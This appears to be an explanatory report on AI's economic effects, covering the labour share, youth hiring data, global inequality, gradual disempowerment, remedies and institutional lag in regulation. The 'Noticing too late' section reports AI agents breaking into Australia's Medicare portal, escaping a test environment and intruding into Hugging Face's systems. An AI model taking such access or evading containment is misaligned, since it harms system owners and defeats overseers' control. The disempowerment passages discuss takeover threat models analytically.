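A ten-point fall in the labour share would be very unusual. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that the American labour share has stayed close to 60% for more than a century, although some official measures show a drop of several points since 2000. Workers who own company shares would get back part of what they lost, but most own few. Federal Reserve figures show that the richest tenth of American households hold nearly nine tenths of all household-owned shares.

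AI has so far produced only small gains to divide. American executives estimate its contribution to productivity at about 0.6% over three years, too small to show up in the labour share. The best evidence on how a large productivity gain affects pay comes from much earlier periods.

### Engels' pause

In the early decades of Britain's industrialisation, output grew while wages barely moved. The economic historian Robert Allen named this period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory workers in 1845. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages, which are adjusted for prices, rose by 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% compared with 90%.

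The figures for 1780–1840 would mean that the labour share fell by 23%, for example from 60% to 46%, if the prices of what workers bought had not changed relative to the prices of what they made. But food became more expensive relative to cotton cloth, which accounts for some of the gap between output and wages. Robert Allen also found that the rate of profit doubled between 1800 and 1840, which is harder to explain by food prices.

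Historians still disagree about how much wages grew. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated in 1983 that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein, using a new price index and allowing for unemployment, found in 1998 that workers' living standards had improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Gregory Clark later estimated faster growth than Feinstein had, and Robert Allen replied that most of the difference came from Clark's price index. Workers probably also worked more hours per year, so hourly pay may have risen even less than Feinstein thought.

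The cause is also in dispute. Robert Allen argues that new machines raised the demand for capital while savings were scarce, so owners of capital earned high profits. They invested those profits, and once there was enough capital, wages began to rise with output. Others point to Britain's growing population, the wars with France and the tariffs on imported grain, none of which came from technology. If Allen is right, a similar pause could follow AI, since developers and cloud companies are short of chips and investing heavily. But the pause in Britain lasted sixty years, longer than a working life, and many of the hand-loom weavers who lost their living to the power loom died before wages recovered.

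### Young workers in exposed jobs

Some of the clearest signs of displacement by AI are in the hiring of young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow a fixed group of firms with 3.5 to 5 million workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do.

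Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15% on the same measure. It came mainly from less hiring, with little change in how many people left, and it did not appear among experienced workers or in base pay.

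The 19% gap doesn't measure job losses alone, because it also widens when young people move from exposed to unexposed occupations. Suppose each group of occupations employs 100 young people, and five then take unexposed jobs because the exposed ones have stopped hiring. The groups now employ 95 and 105, a gap of nearly 10%, although everyone is still employed. Such moves may explain some of the measured gap, but they can't explain all of it, because in the ADP data total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 2% while employment in every older group grew.

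Rising interest rates are a rival explanation for the fall in young workers' jobs, because they cut hiring in software and other industries that expanded when rates were low. Iscenko and Millet (2026) reject AI as the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer jobs. Employment also fell mostly where people use AI to do a task for them, and held steady or grew where they use it to help with their own work, a difference that rising interest rates would not be expected to produce.

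Other facts weaken the case for AI as the cause. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for the education each occupation requires, and some of the difference between occupations began before ChatGPT. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records. They explain in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026) that much of this discrepancy is in education, health care and public administration. They call their results descriptive and find no sign of job losses across the economy. Employment in their sample rose 6% overall and 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

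A brief from SIEPR, a policy research institute at Stanford, cites other studies that found a fall in the hiring of young exposed workers in the United States and Britain. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found the same fall in French administrative records in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports their figures for workers aged 21 to 29. Between November 2022 and March 2026, hires on permanent contracts fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed, a shortfall of about 75,000 hires a year.

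Young French workers in those jobs also left them less often. Exits from permanent contracts fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and by 6% in the least exposed. Suppose a firm used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 100. If it now hires 72 and loses 77, its staff shrinks by only five a year, but graduates find 28 fewer openings. This fits the study's finding that firms which use AI intensively have about the same total employment as others. The drop in exits also makes the cause harder to identify. Employers need fewer replacements when fewer people leave, and people stay in their jobs when they see few vacancies, so hiring and exits could both have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI.

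There is less evidence for the AI explanation in Canada. In November 2026, Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI had caused the fall in youth hiring (CityNews, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, 2026). Head Topics reported that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations, but it dates the trend from 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

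### Why trials point the other way

In randomised trials, AI has often helped the weakest workers most. Brookings describes a writing experiment in which ChatGPT saved time, raised average quality and narrowed the gap between good and bad writers, much like the customer-support study. This seems to contradict the payroll data, since young workers are the least experienced.

The two findings are compatible because trials study people who already have the job. Suppose a support centre must answer 1,200 questions a day. It has ten experts who answer 60 each and 20 novices who answer 30 each. If AI lets novices answer 40 and does nothing for experts, the centre needs only 15 novices. Each remaining novice is a third more productive, but a quarter of the novice jobs have gone. If lower costs bring in enough new customers, the centre keeps all 20, but a trial can't show whether that will happen.

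Who gains also depends on which tasks AI takes over. Brookings points out that when AI takes over the simple parts of a job, expertise becomes more valuable and beginners lose their usual way in. When it takes over the hardest parts, more people can do the job, which can push down its pay. A beginner might therefore gain from AI in one occupation and lose in another.

Another kind of study compares firms. In one described by AI World, Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum examined 62 million workers at 285,000 firms, counting a firm as an AI adopter if it advertised for staff to integrate AI. Adopters sharply slowed junior hiring from early 2023, while their senior employment kept growing. The next table compares what can be learned from each study design.

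| Evidence | What it compares | What it can separate from AI | What it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll records (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Young people in more and less exposed jobs | A slump that hits all young workers equally | Differences in education, moves between jobs |
| Contract records (Bergeaud and colleagues) | Hires and exits, by exposure | Dismissals from a lack of hiring | Whether fewer exits caused the fall in hires |
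| Firms that adopt AI (AI World) | Adopters and other firms over time | Shocks that hit all firms | The reasons those firms adopted AI |
| Randomised trials (Brookings) | People with and without a tool | Almost anything else that affects the task | Later changes in hiring, pay and prices |

AI is probably reducing the hiring of beginners in some office jobs. Studies of occupations and studies of adopting firms have different weaknesses, but both suggest this. It is unknown how much of the 19% gap AI caused. If the effect lasts, beginners will lose both a first salary and the experience they need to become senior workers.

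### Owners and users

Money that firms save on staff goes to their owners, their customers or the companies that sell them AI. If a translation agency halves its costs and keeps its prices, its owners gain, but if rivals then cut their prices, its customers gain. French firms expect the first outcome for now. Genre and Parpais report that some 7,000 firms surveyed by the Banque de France in early 2026 expected AI to raise productivity and slightly reduce employment over three years, but not to cause a significant fall in their selling prices.

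Chip makers earned large profits before AI developers did. Nvidia earned $73 billion in profit in its financial year to January 2025. Anthropic spent about twice its revenue in 2025, so its owners' gains that year came from the rising value of their shares. Those gains depend on profits that investors expect later, and they can vanish if competition keeps prices low.

Users have gained a great deal that doesn't show up in profits or wages. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would want to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was about $98, which comes to roughly $97 billion for 2024 when multiplied by 82 million users and twelve months. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized sales were $2.1 billion at the start of that year. People's answers to such questions are imprecise, but the estimate would have to be many times too high for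 the developers to have captured most of the value.

Earlier inventions followed a similar pattern. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since the Second World War, and that consumers had received most of the rest. This happened because competitors copied the innovations, and AI companies can still catch up with the leading developers within months. The pattern would apply less to a model that its developer never sells.

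Cheap AI does not replace a lost wage, however. A laid-off copywriter may value a free chatbot at $98 a month and still be unable to pay the rent. The gains are also spread across everyone who uses AI, while a job loss falls on one household.

### Rich countries and poor ones

*Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (Irish Examiner, July 2026) reported that a UN panel had proposed a shared framework for responsible AI development, as adoption grows unevenly across the world. The UN Development Programme gave a similar warning about inequality in *The Next Great Divergence* (2025).

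The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 40% in emerging ones and 26% in low-income countries, either by helping people do them or by taking over their tasks. Poor countries therefore have less to lose at first, but also less to gain. A 2025 IMF working paper, *The Global Impact of AI*, found that AI could boost growth in advanced economies more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Such projections depend on assumptions about how much work AI will take over, which nobody has yet observed.

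A small difference in growth rates can produce a large income gap if it lasts. The ratio of Western incomes to those elsewhere nearly quadrupled between 1820 and 2000, although Western incomes grew only about 0.74 percentage points a year faster. If AI gave rich countries an extra half a percentage point of annual growth for a decade, the ratio of their incomes to those of poor countries would rise by about 5%. Over a century, the increase would be about 65%.

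Poor countries could also lose income they now earn by selling cheap labour. Suppose a British company pays $1 million a year to a call centre in the Philippines and replaces it with an AI service that costs $300,000. The company saves $700,000, the American developer receives $300,000, and the Philippines loses $1 million, less whatever the staff earn in their next jobs. But the same countries could gain from software that helps beginners do expert work, especially if they have few doctors or engineers.

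Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, argue that institutions may diverge as well as incomes. They draw on Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's account of how the Black Death turned small institutional differences between Western and Eastern Europe into large ones. The plague killed between 30% and 50% of Europe's population and made labour scarce. In Western Europe, workers used their new bargaining power and feudalism weakened, while in Eastern Europe lords held wages down and serfdom grew stronger.

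Nagar and Eaves expect more divergence if AI improves quickly and stays concentrated, because leading countries would be building agencies to supervise AI agents while others were still connecting people to the internet. Slow progress and rapid spread would give governments time to copy one another. They reason from cases and make no measurable forecast. Unlike AI, which makes labour more plentiful, the plague made workers scarce, which helped them wherever their lords were too weak to stop it. With AI, workers may need strong institutions just to keep what they have.

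### If economies stop needing workers

All of this assumes that people can still sell their labour. Kulveit and colleagues consider what happens if AI takes over the new tasks too, and labour's share of income drifts towards zero. They think people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system tries to take power.

One argument is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers, and workers spend their pay. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of the American economy, so firms produce what people want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to pay or to obey. Individual income and payroll taxes raised about 84% of US federal revenue in fiscal year 2024. If AI did the work, a government could collect its money from a few companies, and an AI police force would not refuse orders.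 This shift would only require each firm and ministry to pick the cheaper or faster option, since any that kept using people would fall behind its rivals.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people live comfortably on dividends or state payments but have less and less influence. In the absolute case, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that the economy and the state would correct each other. If the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, it replaces lost wages but gains power over people who have no other income.

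The main historical evidence that citizens lose influence when a government depends little on taxing them comes from rentier states, which live on oil or other resources, but this evidence is mixed. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison and adds that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Saudi citizens have very little say in government, but they receive generous benefits. Norway is rich in oil and remains a strong democracy, probably because it had firm democratic institutions and a working tax system before it found the oil. If so, a country's institutions when the new income arrives matter as much as where the income comes from.

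The most detailed reply is Tom Davidson's forum post *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. Davidson argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own the capital. They could have AI invest for them and would still decide what to buy. Wealth and power would be extremely concentrated, but the few people who held them would remain in charge. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power, even though AI does what its users want, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals.

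Defenders of the original argument answer that owning something on paper may not be enough. Kings kept their titles long after parliaments took over their powers. Property also depends on a state that enforces it. People who lose their savings can now go back to work, but they would not have that fallback if they lost their shares in an economy that needs no workers. Critics respond that kings mostly gave up power after civil wars and revolutions, so the example is closer to a seizure of power than to a gradual drift.

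Both sides accept that people who live on wages could lose their income and much of their political weight, so for most people the dispute matters less than it seems. They disagree mainly about whether the remaining owners would keep control. The claim about wage earners depends on AI doing nearly everything people can do, at lower cost. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls while people are still needed for even a modest share of tasks, those tasks could become the bottleneck and the pay for doing them could rise.

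Payroll and tax data show no such collapse today. Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to track AI's share of national income separately from labour's and capital's, because a fall in labour's share would not by itself show whether people still made the decisions.

### What each remedy would change

Governments have proposed or used many ways to spread the gains, each acting on a different part of the process. In the example where output rises to 120 and the labour share falls from 60% to 50%, workers receive 60 instead of the 72 they would have received at the old share. A 20% tax on owners' income of 60 would raise the 12 needed to make up the difference.

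| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on capital, paid out to citizens | Income after tax | Who owns the firms, who does the work |
| Tax on AI use | The cost of replacing a worker | Ownership |
| Public stakes in AI firms | Ownership | Which jobs disappear |
| Training | Which tasks people can do | How many tasks need people |
| Cheap access | Who can use AI, and at what price | Ownership, lost wages |

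The existing tax system may be speeding up displacement. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at 25% to 33% and equipment and software at about 5%. At those rates, a firm could save money by automating a task even if a worker and a machine cost the same before tax. Bringing the two rates closer would reduce that incentive, though owners could respond by investing less or moving their profits abroad.

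A tax on tokens, the units in which developers sell AI, would mostly deter "so-so automation", which saves little. Society loses least by delaying this kind of automation. Suppose a task costs $10 when a person does it, and the tax is 30%. If AI could do the task for $8, the tax raises the price to $10.40 and the firm keeps the worker. If AI could do it for $1, the firm pays $1.30 and automates anyway. But the tax would also fall on novices who use AI to work better, and firms could avoid it by running open-weight models on their own computers.

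Public ownership would give citizens the same 12 if the public held a fifth of all capital. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, and Alaska's oil fund pays every resident a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. A government that buys AI shares at the market price gains only if profits beat what investors already expect. It could do better by taking shares in return for something it controls, as the American government did in August 2025, when it took about 10% of the chip maker Intel in exchange for grants it had already promised. Kulveit and colleagues' worry about dependence applies to a state fund as much as to a benefit. A later government would find it harder to take away shares that each citizen owned, although people could sell them early and be left with nothing.

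Training helps if there are jobs to move into. It would do little for a graduate in France who already has the right skills and finds 28% fewer openings. A subsidy for hiring beginners would address that problem more directly. Brookings reports that short courses called micro-credentials are spreading, but that the OECD sees only limited evidence that employers value them.

Cheap access to AI works by making its users more productive. In Singapore, which has programmes to help smaller firms adopt AI, the share of those firms using it rose from 4.2% in 2023 to 14.5% in 2024. Brookings says most of the new use was of easily available generative AI tools, so the programmes may explain only part of the rise. Cheap access is the only remedy in the table that also reaches poorer countries without a transfer between governments. But it can also speed up the displacement of workers, because it makes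 AI cheaper for employers too.

The token-tax paper argues that governments should pass such taxes early, before they lose their reasons to care about citizens. Davidson would rather wait, because a gradual problem becomes easier to understand as it develops and AI could help solve it. Waiting is reasonable for remedies that depend on details nobody knows yet, such as the right tax rate. Waiting to settle ownership is riskier, because people have the most bargaining power while employers still need their work and governments still need their taxes.

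## Why laws, schools and public bodies change slowly

A government that decides to tax AI profits, or to give every citizen a stake in AI firms, still has to draft a law, pass it, hire people to run the scheme and defend it in court. Meanwhile, developers keep releasing stronger models. The time between a technical change and the matching change in laws, schools, public bodies or customs is called institutional lag, and sociologists have argued for a century about how to measure it.

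### Cultural lag

The American sociologist William Ogburn named the problem "cultural lag" in *Social Change* (1922). He distinguished a society's machines, buildings and goods from the laws, customs and institutions that people use to live with them. The machines usually change first, so for a time people follow rules that suited the old machines.

Ogburn's main example was injury at work. Injured American workers had to sue their employers for negligence, which worked tolerably when tools were simple and accidents rare. From about 1840, however, judges gave employers strong defences. An employer owed nothing if the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, had been careless, or had been hurt by a fellow worker's mistake. Factories and railways then made accidents common. Ogburn applied a death rate from the 1910s, about one per 1,000 men in industrial work each year, to the 3.5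 million such men in 1870. This gave an estimated 3,500 deaths that year and about 300,000 over the next four decades. By the end of 1915, most industrial states had passed workmen's compensation laws, which pay injured workers without a lawsuit. Ogburn thought the country had needed them since 1850–1870, so the law had lagged by about half a century.

That figure depends on the starting date. The lag is 65 years if it starts in 1850, 45 if it starts in 1870, and 31 if it starts in 1884, when Germany had a system that Americans could have copied. In *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, Osborne concludes that nobody can measure, disprove or replicate the hypothesis, and that Ogburn selected cases that favoured it. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* traces how the idea stayed popular although critics had shown how subjective it was.

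These are strong objections to cultural lag as a general law of history. They apply less to a comparison of two stated dates, because a reader who rejects the starting date can choose another and recalculate the gap. Ogburn also accepted that some proposed reforms are bad, so the absence of legislation does not prove that anyone has been slow to act.

His explanation of the delay has held up better than his measurements. Most state legislatures met only every two years. Workers suffered the accidents, but passing a law required the consent of people who didn't, including the employers who would have to pay.

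### The Collingridge dilemma

Ogburn described societies that react to a technology after it has arrived. The British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why they don't steer it sooner. People can easily change a technology in its early stages, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

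Leaded petrol is an example of slow regulation. American companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and for decades regulators relied on a mistaken "safe" level of exposure from the work of one leading expert, Robert Kehoe. By the 1970s refineries and car engines had been designed around lead, and the United States did not ban it in fuel for road vehicles until 1996.

Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to reverse. Suppose a hospital can buy an AI tool on a five-year contract that it can't cancel, for £1 million a year, or on a yearly contract for £1.2 million. The long contract costs £5 million whether or not the tool works. The yearly one costs £6 million if the hospital keeps the tool for five years, and £1.2 million if it drops the tool after one. The yearly contract is therefore cheaper on average if the chance of dropping the tool after a year is above about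 21%. Collingridge found the least reversible choices in projects with long lead times, large units and special infrastructure, such as nuclear power. A $38 billion data centre fits that description, unlike a monthly chatbot subscription. Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, though it costs little.

Some critics think Collingridge drew too sharp a line between technology and society, as if engineers finished a product and the public then received it. They would rather involve outsiders during development. Genus and Stirling defend much of his work, but point out that he never explained how to decide whom a technology affects, or how those people could gain influence over powerful firms. The dilemma also fits some AI harms badly. Governments already know a good deal about fake intimate images and automated fraud, so lack of knowledge can't explain all of their delay.

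### How long each step takes

A public response has to pass through several steps. Somebody notices the problem, enough people agree on a remedy, legislators pass it, an agency hires staff and enforces it, and legislators revise it when it goes wrong. The table compares three slow responses with a fast one.

| Response | Need apparent | Law passed | Working in practice | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
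| Compensation for injured workers, United States | 1850–1870 | 1910–1915 in most industrial states | About 1915 | Agreeing who should pay |
| Seat belts, United States | About 1930 | 1966 | Early 1990s, when most people wore them | Agreeing, then changing habits |
| Schooling to age 16, England and Wales | 1944 | 1944 | 1972 | Finding money, teachers and buildings |
| Covid-19 vaccine, United States | January 2020 | 2004 (emergency powers) | December 2020 | Trials |

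Courts delayed workers' compensation by striking down early laws in Maryland, Montana and New York. Once a few laws had survived, other states quickly copied them. Five states had such a law in force at the start of 1912, and 42 of the 48 had one a decade later.

Britain had trouble staffing the enforcement of its factory laws. Parliament limited the working hours of apprentices in cotton mills in 1802 but left enforcement to local magistrates and volunteers, who did little. It appointed the first professional factory inspectors in 1833, four for the whole country, and did not require mill owners to fence dangerous machinery until 1844. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) reports that steam engine owners opposed regulation by arguing that rapid innovation made rules obsolete, while boiler explosions remained frequent into the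 early 1900s.

American road deaths passed 30,000 a year around 1930. Congress passed the first major federal car safety law in 1966, ten months after the lawyer Ralph Nader attacked the industry in *Unsafe at Any Speed*. New cars had to have seat belts from 1968, but only about 14% of people wore them in 1983. The first state law requiring people to wear them took effect in New York at the end of 1984. Regulators proposed requiring airbags in 1969, but a later administration dropped the rule, the Supreme Court made it reconsider, and airbags became mandatory in all new cars only in the late 1990s.

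A school reform can become law long before there are enough teachers and classrooms to carry it out. The 1944 Education Act required the school leaving age in England and Wales to rise to 16 as soon as this was practicable, but it didn't rise to 16 until 1972. If an age group has 600,000 pupils and schools need a teacher for every 20, one more compulsory year takes 30,000 extra teachers, and classrooms for them. American towns moved faster because thousands of local districts could build high schools without waiting for each other. About 9% of young Americans finished high school in 1910, and about half did in 1940.

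Vaccines had usually taken many years to develop, and the mumps vaccine of the 1960s was unusually quick at about four. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first vaccine against the virus on 11 December. The work went quickly partly because researchers had already spent years on messenger RNA and related coronaviruses, Congress had given the FDA its emergency powers in 2004, and the agency had experts on its staff. The epidemic also helped, because infections were so common that a trial of about 43,000 people needed only months to record the 170 cases that showed the vaccine worked.

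Governments also paid companies to overlap steps that normally follow one another. Three 12-month steps take 36 months in sequence, but only 20 if each starts four months after the one before. If an early step fails, the money already spent on later steps is wasted. Governments accepted that risk by ordering doses before they knew the results. The eleven months don't include most of the time needed to notice the problem, pass laws and hire staff, because others had done that work in advance.

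### How far AI moves in the meantime

If a measure of capability doubles every d months and a response takes L months, the measure will have grown by a factor of 2^(L/d) by the time the response arrives. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The table uses rounded versions of these figures.

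| Doubling time (d) | Growth over 12 months | Growth over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (trend since 2019) | 3.3 times | 35 times |
| 4 months (since 2023) | 8 times | 512 times |
| 3 months (since 2024) | 16 times | 4,096 times |

Four months is the most reasonable figure to use, because the three-month rate is based on a short period and few models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives the four-month rate in its account of METR's November update, in which METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

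Small errors in the doubling time, d, greatly change the projected growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take over each task, and d changed by less than 10% in every version. But if d is 10% above 4 months, at 4.4, growth over 36 months is about 290 times, and if it is 10% below, at 3.6, growth is 1,024 times.

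In the formula, halving the response time has the same effect as halving the speed of progress. With a doubling time d of 4 months, growth during a 36-month response is 512-fold. Shortening the response to 18 months reduces that to about 23-fold, as does lengthening the doubling time to 8 months.

### Why 512 times the score is not 512 times the effect

AI time horizons rose 90-fold in 32 months, from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Over roughly the same three years, executives in the Yotzov survey thought AI had raised their firms' productivity by 0.29%.

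Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long tasks take people with how difficult they are for 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

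The tasks also differ from most jobs because they are mostly software, machine-learning and security problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its human testers, like new hires, have little background knowledge of each task, and that models do worse on messier work. In the November update, METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the results useful.

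Even if the length of task that AI can complete, its time horizon, were measured perfectly, social effects would not rise steadily with it. Suppose a job consists of eight-hour tasks. Raising the horizon from five minutes to an hour does almost nothing for the employer, raising it from four hours to sixteen may transform the work, and further increases change little. Harm can also jump when a model first becomes able to break into a certain kind of system. The horizon's doubling rate therefore indicates how outdated a rule's assumptions may be when the rule takes effect, but it is a poor predictor of damage.

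### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before they had finished the original text. They adopted the Act in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). The main obligations, which cover "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, were to apply from 2 August 2026.

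The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems did not take effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The first date is six years and seven months after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, long enough for something that doubles every seven months to grow about 2,600-fold.

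Legislators were slow, and missing technical standards caused further delay. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have the standards and guidelines before the duties began, but the standards weren't ready. A firm can't easily prove that its hiring software is accurate enough until a standard defines the accuracy required. Narrow bans need much less preparation. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, also prohibits AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives a start date for that ban of 2 December 2026, little more than four months after publication.

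### Noticing too late

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Faster legislation would not have helped during those three months, because the people who could respond didn't know about the breach.

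OpenAI also noticed problems late. Torreggiani and colleagues report that its agents opened unauthorised channels out of a test environment in May, but the company detected this only in mid-July, after Hugging Face had disclosed that the agents had broken into its systems. Governments depend on the companies for such information, so their own delay in responding is added to the company's delay in noticing.

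American states have started to require disclosure. METR lists laws covering frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois, and California gives large developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to a state office. That would help California learn of incidents sooner, but it doesn't require anyone to tell a foreign government that an agent has entered its portal, and it may not cover a breach with minor effects. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 3 September 2026) treats the summer's incidents as a warning shot.

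Britain and China both announced plans on AI in November, but neither announcement created a duty that an inspector could enforce. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from the Prime Minister's Office, says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. Business Quarter reported that Burnham indicated international principles should come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September. China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of a system (ifeng, *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*).

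### Public bodies as users

Officials who use AI themselves are more likely to see what it can and can't do. Britain's National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies in 2023 and found that 37% had deployed AI, usually for one or two purposes. The US Government Accountability Office counted 571 AI uses at 11 federal agencies in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. These increases started from a very low base, and one clerk's trial counts the same as a system that handles millions of claims.

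Some public services use AI on a large scale. *AI失控，财富脱钩* (2026), a commentary uploaded to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that a diagnosis aid from iFlytek had reached more than 77,000 local clinics and health centres by the end of 2025 and given over 1.1 billion suggestions. It cites no source for these numbers, which don't show how often doctors followed the advice. It also quotes a legislator who found that the best systems were in leading hospitals, while small clinics struggled with old computers.

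Governments also need people who understand the newest models. Nagar and Eaves argue that the technical information many governments receive is months or even years out of date. If time horizons double every four months, a year-old briefing describes systems with an eighth of the current time horizon. Nagar and Eaves recommend opening offices near developers, as Britain's AI Security Institute has done in Silicon Valley, or setting up in-house laboratories like France's.

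### Arguments for slowness

On the normal-technology view, AI will spread gradually, so a law that takes five years may still arrive before most of the effects. This argument is plausible for hospitals but weak for harms that can happen without an institution adopting AI, such as when an agent that Australia had not adopted entered its health portal.

Slow procedure also protects people from the state. Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to look for overpaid welfare benefits. The scheme divided a person's annual income evenly across 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for six months appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, and could receive a demand for repayment. Officials had legal advice in 2014 that this method did not fit the law. The government went ahead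 and raised about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people before a court case ended the practice. The scheme did not use advanced AI, and a proper legal check would have delayed or stopped it.

A third defence of slow change is that old laws already cover new tools. Fraud is a crime whether or not a chatbot writes the letter. Torreggiani and colleagues note that in 2026 American juries returned landmark verdicts against Meta and YouTube over harm to young people, years after the platforms had spread. Old laws can also leave gaps. Nagar and Eaves cite a 2024 study in which social media platforms took down deepfakes reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations. American law gave platforms a strong reason to act on copyright complaints but no equivalent reason to protect the person in the picture.

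Delay also harms people who would have benefited. Soft Machines' *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation* makes the general case that failing to innovate can be irresponsible. Nagar and Eaves give a reason to think that slow legal change can delay useful AI, since firms told the European Commission that uncertainty over matters such as liability was among the main barriers to adopting it.

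### Rules that are ready in advance

Legislators can decide in advance what will happen when a model reaches a stated capability, much as Congress gave the FDA its emergency powers 16 years before Covid-19. Suppose a response takes 36 months, 30 of which are spent reaching agreement and passing legislation. If a trigger rule completes that work early, the response arrives six months after the capability appears. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows 2.8 times in those six months, compared with 512 times in 36 months.

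*Coordinated Pausing* sets out such a scheme, in which developers test each model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses the relevant work and notifies the others, who pause too. Work resumes when adequate precautions are in place. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that a laboratory should pause if it detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which capabilities are sufficiently dangerous, and the survey did not settle that.

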